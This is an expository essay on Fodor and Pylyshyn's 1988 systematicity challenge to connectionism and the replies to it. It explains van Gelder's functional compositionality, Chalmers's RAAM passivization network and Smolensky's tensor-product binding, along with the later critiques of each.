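# Chalmers, van Gelder and other replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge

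## The 1988 challenge and van Gelder's two kinds of compositionality

Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted links. In the 1980s it became a serious rival to the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not explain the systematicity of thought, which is the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think structurally related thoughts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They held that a symbol system is systematic because of the way it works, whereas a network is systematic only by luck, unless it merely implements a symbol system.

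The philosophers Tim van Gelder and David Chalmers wrote early replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Van Gelder denied that a representation of something complex has to contain representations of its parts. Chalmers objected to the form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and trained a small network as a counterexample.

### Networks and symbol systems

A connectionist network is a simplified model of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* opens by describing units as analogous to neurons and weights as measures of the strength of the links between units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its link, adds up the results, and changes its own state accordingly, usually by some threshold rule. The weights are the network's only memory. Training presents the network with examples and adjusts the weights in response to feedback.

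The modeller decides what the units stand for. In a localist network, each concept has its own unit. In 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman gave the example of networks with one node for a grammatical role such as agent and another for a relation such as "daughter of". In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and the same units are also part of the patterns for other concepts.

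Connectionists cared a good deal about this difference, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it hardly mattered. A pattern spread over a hundred units has a hundred parts, but those parts need not be constituents in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". The individual units may stand for nothing, or they may stand for small features, so that the pattern for CUP includes a unit for "has a handle". In their view, even such a feature belongs to the concept's definition and is not a part of the concept itself, just as the phrase "unmarried man" is not a part of the word "bachelor".

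In a classical architecture, also called a language of thought, complex symbols contain simpler symbols as constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they combine. That dependence is compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls a fundamental presupposition of most present work in semantics. The system's operations also respond to this structure, so one operation can apply to anything of the form "P and Q", regardless of the content or length of P and Q.

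Fodor and Pylyshyn meant "contain" physically. Suppose that F maps each expression to the brain state that realizes it. Then there has to be some physical relation B, the same one every time, such that

F(P & Q) = B(F(P), F(Q)).

The rule also applies within P and Q, so "(A & B) & C" gets its physical form from applying the rule twice. These physical properties must also be what causes the system's behavior. A machine that stored well-structured expressions but behaved the same way regardless of their structure would not count as classical.

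Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever a token of the form "P & Q" appears on it, the machine writes a token of "P" (a token is a particular physical occurrence of a symbol). The inscription "A & B" contains an inscription of "A", so the machine only has to copy that part. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A & B" linked to another node labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. The first node's label contains an "A", but the node itself doesn't, and someone could swap all the labels without changing what the machine does.

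### The argument from systematicity

An older argument for mental symbols starts from productivity, people's apparent ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this argument was sound, but the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had rejected its premise because people struggle with even moderately nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns which finite abilities occur together and doesn't assume an unlimited one.

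The argument begins with language. A traveller who learns from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position, because they know the grammar. For example, one rule of English allows sentences made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then anyone who knows the rule can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If sentences had no parts, understanding one would help a speaker understand another about as much as understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".

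Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so a person who understands both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" can think both thoughts. In their view, the two abilities go together because the two mental representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. The parts must also mean roughly the same thing in both representations. Systematicity fails for idioms because their words don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kick the bucket".

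The premise that thought is systematic looks hard to deny for speakers of a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals. They supposed that any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They conceded that this claim about animals was empirical, but offered a bet instead of experiments.

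Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from inference. A mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" will also infer P from "P and Q". On the classical account, one operation draws both inferences, because both premises are conjunctions and the operation detaches a conjunct. A network can also draw both if it has a node for each premise and a link from each to the node for P, but a modeller could just as easily leave out one of the links. The architecture therefore allows a mind that simplifies conjunctions with one, three or five members but not those with two, four or six, or a mind that simplifies only premises it acquired on a particular day of the week.

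So Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that connectionist architecture allows both systematic and unsystematic networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) makes the same point in terms of defaults. A network that infers "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" does not by default also infer "Ann introduced someone to Claire", whereas a symbolic system does, because its inferences operate on constituents. A connectionist could add a postulate that every network in nature with a node for "a bears R to b" also has one for "b bears R to a". Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this move and replied that such a postulate only restates the fact, when a theory should provide a mechanism that makes it true. The only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture.

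They also considered how networks might represent thoughts without constituents. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary as the set of active features {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This scheme becomes ambiguous when the network represents two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two, but the network would need about as many primitive features as there are sentences in the language. Systematicity would still be unexplained, since the unit for John-agent is no more related to the unit for John-patient than to the one for "has a handle". A connectionist could give the features an internal syntax, but that would mean adopting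 the classical view.

### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to the idea that the brain is a network and the mind a symbol system. A VAX, a common computer of the period, is also a network in which excitation spreads and flips threshold elements, yet at the level where it handles data it is an ordinary symbol-processing machine. In the same way, a neural network could be the lower-level machinery that implements a classical mind, which would leave the symbolic explanation of thought in place. On that reading, connectionism is a theory of the hardware and explains no more about thinking than biochemistry does.

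This makes the argument a dilemma, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents it as one. A network that does not implement a classical system will fail to reproduce the systematicity of human thought, while one that does may well succeed but is no alternative to the classical theory. The second horn made the challenge so hard to meet by experiment, because a connectionist who builds a systematic network still has to show that it does not implement a symbol system. This horn is also the more disputed one. Even *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, which defends the demand for an explanation, finds "excellent reasons" to be critical of the conclusion that networks can at best model how the brain implements a classical architecture.

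Fodor and Pylyshyn ended their paper by listing the options they thought connectionists had. Connectionists could keep representations unstructured, or accept structured representations but insist that only association operates on them. They could also settle for a theory of implementation, or limit their claims to mental processes that really are statistical inference. The list omits representations with non-classical structure and processes sensitive to that structure, which is the option van Gelder takes up in his reply.

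### Van Gelder's distinction

What does it take for a representation to be built out of parts? Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, answered that there are two quite different ways, and that the 1988 argument had considered only one of them. His question is about how representations get put together, and he spelled it out as a set of conditions on a whole scheme of representation. Any compositional scheme has

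- (a) a set of primitive types, usually finite, with no limit on the number of tokens of each;
- (b) a set of expression types, usually unbounded, again with any number of tokens of each;
- (c) constituency relations over these types, so that C(R₁, R₂) means that expressions of type R₂ have expressions of type R₁ as constituents. The relations are transitive (a constituent of a constituent is a constituent) and nothing is a constituent of itself.

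With unboundedly many expression types, a scheme needs recursive rules that settle which of them it allows. Those rules are its grammar.

All of this concerns types. It leaves open what a token of a complex expression looks like, on paper or in a brain. To settle that, the scheme needs samples of the primitives and a mode of combination, a procedure for making a token of the whole out of tokens of the parts. Familiar schemes, such as English or the notation of logic, go on to meet two more conditions:

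- (d) primitive tokens are symbols, each with a distinct physical pattern, so that no token could belong to two types at once;
- (e) the mode of combination is concatenative.

In a concatenative mode of combination, every token of an expression must literally contain a token of each of its constituents, and of their constituents in turn. A token of "(P & Q)", for example, must have some portion or feature that passes the test for being a "P", another that passes the test for being an "&", and so on. The written expression does, since there is a "P" between the brackets. Van Gelder called this concatenative compositionality, and he took it to be what the classical approach requires. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's definition of a physical symbol system, the founding statement of that approach, refers to symbol tokens that stand in some physical relation to each other, such as being side by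 side, which requires all of them to be present.

Condition (e) can go, however, if something weaker takes its place:

- (e′) there are general, effective and reliable processes for producing expressions from their constituents, and for decomposing the expressions into those constituents again.

A scheme that meets (e′) has functional compositionality. Its processes can combine parts into an expression and recover them from it, but the parts need not be present in the expression itself. Van Gelder admitted that such processes are hard to design without simply stringing symbols together, and he thought this was one reason why concatenative languages are so common.

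### Gödel numerals

His example comes from Kurt Gödel's device for coding the formulas of logic as numbers. Each primitive symbol gets a number. To code a formula, write down the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, one for each symbol in the formula, raise each prime to the number of the symbol in that place, and multiply. Let "not" be 3 and "P" be 5. Then "not P" is

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

To decode 1944, we divide by 2 as many times as it goes evenly, which is three (972, 486, 243), and then by 3, which goes five times (81, 27, 9, 3, 1). The exponents are 3 and 5, so the formula was "not" followed by "P". This never gives the wrong answer, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes. A language that used these numerals in place of the usual notation, "Gödelese", could express everything that propositional logic can, and it would satisfy (e′). But the numeral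 1944 contains no 3 and no 5. Van Gelder meant this literally, pointing out that a 5 has a flat top and nothing in 1944 does.

Van Gelder argued that the physical shape of the token is what matters, because the shape determines what the token can cause. This was his reply to a possible objection that the 5 must be in the number somehow, since a good calculator can extract it. His point also holds when a digit happens to appear in the number. "Not not P" comes to 2³ × 3³ × 5⁵ = 675,000, which contains a 5 only because it is written in decimal. In base eight the same number is 2446270, which has no 5, although the formula still has "P" as a constituent.

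The example also shows that the classical definition depends on what "relation" means. If B in F(P & Q) = B(F(P), F(Q)) could be any function, it could be an arithmetical one, and Gödelese would count as classical. The definition excludes Gödelese because B has to relate two states that are both present.

A classical theorist could accept this and say that the symbols are concatenated at the level of cognition, whatever happens lower down. That would be the obvious way to absorb the whole reply into the second horn of the dilemma, but van Gelder thought it would concede too much. Classical theorists explain what a system does by the causal role of the symbols inside its representations. If the symbols aren't physically there, they have no causal role, and the theorist needs another account of how the processes work. This objection has force against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who insisted in their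 1988 paper that combinatorial structure has a physical counterpart in the brain. It might have less force against a classicist with weaker commitments.

### Structure without constituents

Gödel numbering shows that a scheme can be compositional without being classical, but van Gelder readily acknowledged that Gödel numerals are not a model of the mind. To explain systematicity, he needed something more. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own explanation was that if representations are structured, some will have similar or identical structures, and if mental processes are sensitive to structure, those representations will play similar roles in thought. Van Gelder noticed that this explanation requires similar structures and processes sensitive to them, but doesn't require representations to contain tokens of their constituents. It remained open whether anything other than concatenated symbols could meet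 those requirements.

Van Gelder had some evidence for the first. Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) is a network that compresses a structure of symbols into one fixed-length pattern and decodes it again. Each pattern is a distribution of activity over the hidden units, the ones between input and output, and so is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Connectionists had begun to run cluster analyses, which group these points by how close they are, and representations with a similar grammatical make-up tended to be close together. The representations therefore have internal structure, and their similarities reflect how they were composed. This qualifies van Gelder's own slogan that for the connectionist "representations of structure need not be structured representations". They need not contain symbols, but they must have some structure for a process to respond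 to.

The Gödel example doesn't support the claim about similarity. It proves that parts can be recoverable without being present, but 1944 and 675,000 are not near each other in any way that a simple mechanism could use. The only support for similarity comes from the trained networks, where van Gelder reported it as a tendency.

Connectionists were much further from meeting the second requirement, which was to build network processes that manipulate these patterns in ways that depend on their internal structure, and therefore on the structure of what they represent. Van Gelder wrote that they had "scarcely begun this difficult task". He also gave the best argument for the other side, that such processes might prove infeasible for the full complexity of human thought. He therefore claimed only that connectionists have the raw resources to explain systematicity and that nothing in principle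 prevents them from doing so. This answers the 1988 paper's claim that such an explanation is impossible, but not its demand for a mechanism.

A year later, van Gelder (1990) expanded the eight-page conference paper into a thirty-page article, *Compositionality*, in the journal *Cognitive Science*. He again focused on the mode of combination, but drew a harsher conclusion about Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. He now held that their considerations favour the classical approach over associationism, not over connectionism. Associationism is the old doctrine that ideas without structure call each other up because they have occurred together, and van Gelder thought that presenting it as the connectionist position was attacking a straw man. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, similarly complained that Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed connectionists do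 without structured representation, when many connectionists had been trying to build it into their networks.

The charge seems about half right. The toy machine with its atomic nodes is a very poor sort of network, and in the same year that Pollack published a serious proposal for getting constituent structure into connectionist architectures, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there were none. But they had considered one scheme beyond bare nodes, the sets of role features, and their objections to it are good. They had not considered a scheme that meets (e′) and fails (e).

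Eric Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* lists the 1990 article among the direct counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion, rather than among the attempts to find a flaw in their reasoning. Such a counterexample needs a network that actually behaves systematically, and several had been proposed by the mid-1990s. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), however, Lars Niklasson and van Gelder judged it generally unclear whether the models put forward up to then really met the challenge.

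## Chalmers's objection and his passivization network

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), David Chalmers attacked the form of the 1988 argument before its content. He pointed out that if the argument works, it shows that no network can have a compositional semantics, not even one that implements a Turing machine or a language of thought. But all sides agree that such networks do have a compositional semantics, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves thought that building them was connectionism's best prospect. So the argument as it stands has a false conclusion.

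### An argument that proves too much

On Chalmers's reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn start with a localist network, show that it has no compositional semantics, and then add that "nothing relevant to this discussion is changed" if each node is really a pattern over many units. Every network is either localist or distributed, so the argument covers all of them, with no exception for networks that implement classical systems.

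Chalmers also put the point in terms of sets. Let C be all possible networks, L the localist ones, IMP the ones that implement classical systems, and FP the ones without a compositional semantics. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to conclude that

FP = C − IMP.

What their argument delivers, if moving to distributed representations really changes nothing, is FP = C. That can't be right, because the networks in IMP belong to C and not to FP. If we take away the faulty step, all that remains is

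L ⊆ FP ⊆ C − IMP,

which leaves open whether any distributed network lacks a compositional semantics.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could try adding the exemption for classical implementations. Chalmers compared this to a scientist who claims to prove from biochemistry that life cannot arise on any planet, remembers the Earth, and then concludes that life cannot arise anywhere else. The proof made no exception for the Earth, so life on Earth refutes it. A revised proof that allowed life on Earth would probably allow it on other planets too. Chalmers likewise expected that any revision of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that allowed classical implementations to be systematic would probably allow other networks to be systematic too.

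Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, set out another reading of the 1988 paper, with the exemption built in. On this reading, the argument is about systems in general. Its first premise is that systems whose representations lack classical constituents cannot have a compositional semantics, and its second is that only classical systems have such constituents. The conclusion is that only classical systems and their implementations can have a compositional semantics. Chalmers replied that the first premise begs the question and that the 1988 paper does little to support it. This reading would also make Fodor and Pylyshyn's long discussion of particular networks redundant.

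The charge of begging the question is fair if the premise is meant as a truth of logic, since van Gelder's Gödel numerals are enough to cast doubt on it. But Fodor and Pylyshyn believed something like it because they knew of no other mechanism for systematicity. On that reading, the premise is a conjecture about the best explanation, and the way to refute it is to produce another mechanism.

Eric Lormand thought that Chalmers's refutation failed, but agreed that the 1988 argument did too. According to *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Fodor and Pylyshyn meant that nothing changes if a separate group of units replaces each single unit, because the presence of one group still doesn't guarantee the presence of another. This claim covers only one sort of distributed network, so the absurd conclusion that classical implementations are ruled out no longer follows. But the claim doesn't rule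 out networks with overlapping patterns either. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are two patterns over the same units, any network with the hardware for one has the hardware for the other. The network still has to be able to produce both patterns, but Lormand called this a programming problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think it couldn't be solved.

Lormand's reading seems better, since it doesn't attribute to Fodor and Pylyshyn a conclusion they plainly rejected. But on either reading, their argument doesn't apply to the distributed networks that connectionists cared about.

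### Concepts that move

In a localist network, each concept has a fixed location. The network can represent a combination of concepts only by activating all their units together, so it represents "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" identically. Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had mistakenly carried the assumption of fixed locations over to distributed networks by giving each concept its own fixed group of units.

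A network that implements a Turing machine avoids the problem because its symbols have no fixed location. The machine writes the symbol for the predicate "loves" on whichever square of its tape the computation requires, so different units represent it at different times. Chalmers argued that other distributed networks can avoid the problem in the same way, provided that no fixed configuration of units always and only represents a given concept.

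In Paul Smolensky's tensor-product scheme, a method for binding concepts to roles, a concept moves in this sense by going to new units. More commonly, it moves by changing its pattern across the same hidden units, so the pattern for John depends on where John comes in the sentence. Elman's recurrent network, which reads sentences word by word, represents "Mary hit John" quite differently from "John hit Mary". Chalmers acknowledged that movable representations make a compositional semantics possible but don't guarantee it, and that the standard early networks didn't use them in the right way.

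Chalmers's diagnosis is a little unfair to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The role features they considered already give John different units as agent and as patient, and their complaint that nothing connects the two also applies to movable representations. If the representation of John differs in every position, something has to make the network treat all these patterns as John. The best evidence that a network could do this came from Chalmers's own experiment.

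### From active to passive

Chalmers trained a network to turn sentences like "John loves Michael" into sentences like "Michael is loved by John". He chose this task as a clear case of an operation that depends on structure, and did not claim that people do it the way his network did. His sentences used five names and five verbs, which allowed 125 active sentences (5 subjects × 5 verbs × 5 objects) and 125 passive ones, for a total of 250. The verbs had only one form, so the network received "John love Michael" and "Michael is love by John".

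Each word had a code of 13 units. Hammerton (1998), in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment with a different encoder, lists the codes. Six units mark the part of speech, five pick out the word, and two are spare:

| Word | Part of speech | Word | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 010000 | 10000 | 00 |
| Michael | 010000 | 01000 | 00 |
| love | 001000 | 10000 | 00 |
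| is | 000010 | 10000 | 00 |
| by | 000001 | 10000 | 00 |
| nil (an empty place) | 000000 | 00000 | 00 |

The next component is Chalmers's version of Pollack's RAAM, which had 39 input units (three banks of 13), 13 hidden units and 39 output units. Chalmers trained it to reproduce its input as its output, using back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output. Since 39 values must pass through 13 units, the network has to find a compressed code for each group of three items. After training, the lower half of the network encodes items into this code and the upper half decodes them.

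The code for a group of three has 13 units, like the code for a word, so it can go back into the network as one of three new inputs. In principle, this lets the RAAM encode a tree of any depth, but it also makes the RAAM hard to train. Adamson and Damper (1999), in *B-RAAM*, describe the difficulty as a moving target, because some of the patterns the network must reproduce are its own hidden patterns, which change as it learns. Errors also accumulate when the network decodes a structure level by level.

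An active sentence is a flat tree with three branches, (John love Michael), and the RAAM encodes it in one pass. A passive sentence has two levels, (Michael (is love nil) (by John nil)), and takes three passes. The RAAM encodes "is love nil", then "by John nil", then combines those two codes with the code for "Michael".

The transformation itself is the work of a separate network with 13 input units, 13 hidden units and 13 output units. To turn "John loves Michael" into the passive, the system goes through these steps:

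1. The RAAM compresses the three word codes into one pattern over 13 units.
2. The transformation network takes this pattern as its input and produces another pattern over 13 units.
3. The RAAM decodes the new pattern into the word "Michael" and two further patterns.
4. The RAAM decodes one of those patterns into "is", "love" and "nil", and the other into "by", "John" and "nil".

In the second step, the transformation network gets only the compressed pattern, so no unit receives the code for "John" or any other word. The network has learned from examples which compressed pattern to produce as output.

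### The results

In the first run, Chalmers trained the RAAM on 80 of the 250 sentences and tested it on 80 others. It correctly encoded and decoded 67 of the new sentences (84%). The transformation network then got 26 of 40 new pairs right (65%).

Most of the errors came from the RAAM, as a rough calculation already suggests. For a pair to come out right, the RAAM has to encode the active sentence properly and be able to decode the passive one. If it does each with a probability of 84%, and its failures are independent, then about 70% of the pairs, or 28 of 40, would come out right even with a perfect transformation network. The actual figure was 26.

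Chalmers retrained the RAAM on all 250 sentences, so that no sentence was new to it. He then trained the transformation network on 75 randomly chosen active-passive pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 came out as the correct passive. Another network, trained to turn passives into actives, also scored 100%. Hammerton accepts that the earlier errors came from encoding and decoding rather than the transformation.

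The two papers in which Chalmers argues against Fodor and Pylyshyn report only the second run. They disclose that the RAAM had learned all 250 sentences, but not that the whole system failed on about a third of new sentences. The perfect score is for the transformation network alone, the only part of the system to which the test sentences were new.

Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, showed that a RAAM could do better with the small training set. They kept Chalmers's original set-up, with only 30% of the sentences for training, but changed the word codes to distributed patterns that captured different characteristics for different classes of word, such as nouns and verbs. The system then generalized perfectly, and they attributed the earlier failures to the choice of codes rather than to the RAAM itself.

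Hammerton also found that the codes matter. He gave Chalmers's sentences to a sequential RAAM, which takes in one word at a time, and trained it on 130 of them. With 39 hidden units and ordinary back-propagation, the network reproduced 42% of the training sentences and 22% of the new ones. Hammerton then scrambled the codes, so that each word still had two active units but neither marked its part of speech. The scores fell to 20% and 12.5%. Part of the network's success with grammar therefore came from the modeller, who had marked the words as nouns or verbs in their codes.

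The sentences are also rather easy. In 1997, Robert Callan and Dominic Palmer-Brown replaced the RAAM with a version they derived mathematically, and got 100% on Chalmers's task. According to Hammerton, their method generalizes to structures that are linear combinations of those in training. Its success suggests that Chalmers's new sentences were little more than sums and differences of old ones.

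### Holistic operations

Chalmers considered the experiment a direct counterexample to Fodor and Brian McLaughlin's claim that a representation can support structure-sensitive operations only if it contains tokens of its parts. In his view, the RAAM's codes contain no such tokens, but the transformation network still responded correctly to the structure of sentences it had not been trained on.

Chalmers also claimed that the network did not in any sense implement a classical algorithm. Van Gelder's functional compositionality could not have established this by itself. Chalmers conceded that a network which always decodes its representations before using them is essentially a classical system with an unusual way of storing symbols. His transformation network operates holistically, transforming an encoded structure directly without ever decoding it, whereas a classical system would first have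 to extract "John", "love" and "Michael".

The result counts against Lormand's claim in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that systems taking the shortcut of skipping the decoding step give up general rules and have to learn each case separately. Chalmers's network learned 75 cases and then handled 50 others it hadn't been trained on. But Lormand also argued that adding shortcuts for routine cases doesn't get rid of the language of thought if the system still decodes its representations to reason about unusual ones. Chalmers's experiment doesn't address that argument, since it tested a single routine operation.

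In the 1993 paper, Chalmers denied that the network was a model of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive. He cared that the trained network existed, and training was just a way to get it. He still needed to hold some sentences back from training, because a critic could have called the network a look-up table if he had wired it by hand or trained it on all 125 pairs. A look-up table would have done no better than chance on the 50 new sentences.

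This rules out a look-up table for whole sentences, but the network only had to learn how to move five subjects, five verbs and five objects to their new places, which is much less than learning 125 separate facts. With 75 training pairs, each word appeared in each of its places about 15 times on average. So the network probably never had to handle a familiar name in an unfamiliar role, which is one reason Robert Hadley later denied that it showed strong systematicity.

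### What the codes contained

Chalmers inferred from the way the RAAM works that its codes were distributed, but he did not test this. Imre Balogh did, in a 1994 doctoral thesis that Hammerton describes in detail. Balogh damaged the code for a sentence one unit at a time, for example by setting the unit to zero, and then decoded it to see which words came out wrong. Damaging a unit should do little harm, and about the same harm whichever unit it was, if every unit helps to represent every word, but it should ruin only one word if particular units represent particular words.

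The codes were mostly of the latter kind. A different group of units held the content of each place in the sentence, with a little overlap between groups, and a separate unit indicated whether the sentence was active or passive. Balogh could edit the codes directly, much as one would a classical symbol structure. Balogh concluded that the codes contained tokens of their parts, and suggested that Chalmers had not demonstrated a holistic operation.

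This is the most damaging finding about the experiment. "John" is still movable in Chalmers's sense, since different units represent it as subject and as object. But a representation with a separate place for each word is about as classical as one can be, and turning an active sentence into a passive one could then be just a matter of copying the contents of some places into others. The finding may not extend to every RAAM. Hammerton points out that the task may have been simple enough to allow a localist solution that harder tasks would not, and that Lonnie Chrisman found few units with fixed meanings in a RAAM trained to translate between English and Spanish.

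Hammerton nevertheless defends Chalmers's claim to have shown a holistic operation. He argues that Balogh confused whether a representation is holistic with whether the operation on it is. He defines an operation as holistic if it can act on all the parts of an object at once without searching for them. Chalmers's transformation network does this even if each word has its own group of units.

But although the network's operation still counts as "holistic" under this definition, that no longer supports the argument against Fodor and Pylyshyn. Hammerton accepts that a parallel computer which rearranges a list, with one processor for each item, also performs a holistic operation, and nobody would cite that computer as evidence against classical architecture. To refute the claim that structure-sensitive operations need tokens of the parts, Chalmers needed codes without such tokens, but Balogh's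 analysis indicates that his network's codes contained them.

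## How Fodor and McLaughlin answered

In the main classicist reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in *Cognition* in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued against Paul Smolensky. They did not discuss the kind of network Chalmers built until near the end, where they answered a question from an anonymous reviewer. Brian McLaughlin responded to Chalmers and Elman in his own paper in 1993, and Fodor returned to Smolensky in 1997. Pylyshyn did not co-write any of these replies.

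In 1994, Niklasson and van Gelder knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treated a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient. Every filler is a pattern of activity over one group of units, and every role is a pattern over another group. To bind a filler to a role, the network uses a third group, with one unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. The activity of each binding unit is the product of the activities of its pair:

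(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ × rⱼ.

This grid of products is the tensor product of the two patterns. Adding all the bindings together on the same units gives the representation of the whole structure.

Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), agent (1, 1) and patient (1, −1). The grid then has two rows of two units. The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
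| John as agent | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Mary as agent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| John as patient | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

To find who does the loving in "John loves Mary", we multiply each row by the agent pattern, entry by entry, and add. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the second gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Half of (2, 0) is (1, 0), which is John. Mary contributes nothing because the agent and patient patterns are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them in the same way gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

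Smolensky proved that this works whenever the role patterns are orthogonal, apart from a change in overall size (here a factor of 2). If they aren't, the other fillers get mixed in. With (1, 0) as the patient pattern, the same multiplication would give (2, 1), which is John plus half as much Mary. Even then, the network can get an exact answer by multiplying by a different pattern, in this case (0, 1), as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The network needs at least as many role units as it has independent role patterns.

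The name John is easy to find in the table because it has its own row. But suppose the names are distributed too, with John as (1, 1) and Mary as (1, −1). "John loves Mary" then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Either binding alone would set all four units to 1 or −1, but two units in the sum are 0, so neither binding's pattern is present. Multiplying by the agent pattern and halving still gives (1, 1), which is John. In van Gelder's terms, the scheme has functional but not concatenative compositionality.

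### Can absent parts cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if a token of the first is present whenever a token of the second is. The philosopher Aydede quotes this definition in *Language of Thought*. Smolensky's grids plainly don't meet it. Smolensky had described the parts as imaginary, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something imaginary can't cause anything, so no process in the network can respond to John's being the agent. They also accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure.

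This argument would be strong if it included a reason to think that only tokens of the parts could make a process sensitive to structure. Aydede found no such reason in the paper, only the rhetorical question of how else it could happen. Chalmers offered his passivization network as an answer, but Balogh's damage tests showed a separate group of units for each word's place, which makes that answer doubtful.

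Tensor products provide a cleaner case. Reversing the sign of the second number in each row of the grid for "John loves Mary" changes the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, −1) and (1, 1), which represent "Mary loves John". The same step turns (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (0, −2), the right result for the distributed names. It works for any pair of names, without extracting either name first, because it swaps the agent and patient patterns. This is only arithmetic on a toy example, but researchers also built working versions. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, cites a 1993 network by Miyata, Smolensky and Legendre that transformed active and passive sentences in tensor-product form.

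Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the activities of the four units are causes here, not the pattern for John. Hadley answered that this pattern helps to cause the mathematical regularities in the grid, which in turn cause the systematic behaviour. Causation is transitive, so the pattern is a cause too. He added that a classical constituent may not act very directly either, since an algorithm often has to analyse the whole expression before any part has an effect.

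The appeal to transitivity doesn't seem to answer Fodor and McLaughlin. It makes John's pattern a cause of the grid, but they were asking what drives the process that uses the grid. Still, the absence of John's pattern doesn't establish their conclusion. A tracker can tell what sort of boot made a footprint after the boot is gone, because the print's shape depends on the boot's. Likewise, a process can respond to who did what if the grid differs in the right way whenever the facts about agent and patient differ. The grid does differ in this way, so the argument from causation fails against tensor products.

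Smolensky later claimed that his vectors encode classical trees whose structure explains compositionality "acausally". Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, thought this sounded like "the offer of a free lunch". The complaint has some merit if the trees are supposed to explain behaviour without causing anything. In the toy example, though, the structure is a fact about how the units' activities relate to each other, and those activities cause the behaviour.

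### Systematicity as a law

Fodor and McLaughlin's second argument does not depend on the first. They argued that even showing that a network can be systematic without tokens of the parts would miss the point, because the connectionist's job is "to explain how systematicity could be necessary". In their view, it is a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb (that a stands in relation R to b) can also think bRa.

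Fodor and McLaughlin granted that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa. But the architecture, they argued, would equally allow him to pair aRb with something unrelated, such as zSq. They argued that a classical system has no such freedom, because its representation of aRb has a, R and b as constituents. It must produce tokens of all three to have the thought, so it already has everything it needs for bRa.

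Chalmers called this a red herring. The human brain would also lose its systematicity if someone wired it differently, and nobody concludes that human systematicity isn't a law. If it is a law, it is a law about how minds develop, under which normal development never produces an unsystematic mind. So the relevant question is what the same system would have become in a different environment. A complete connectionist theory would need a property P such that any network with P is systematic, and an account of development on which any reasonable starting state and upbringing lead to a network with P. Chalmers thought that connectionists had supplied the first but not the second, since psychologists still understood so little about development.

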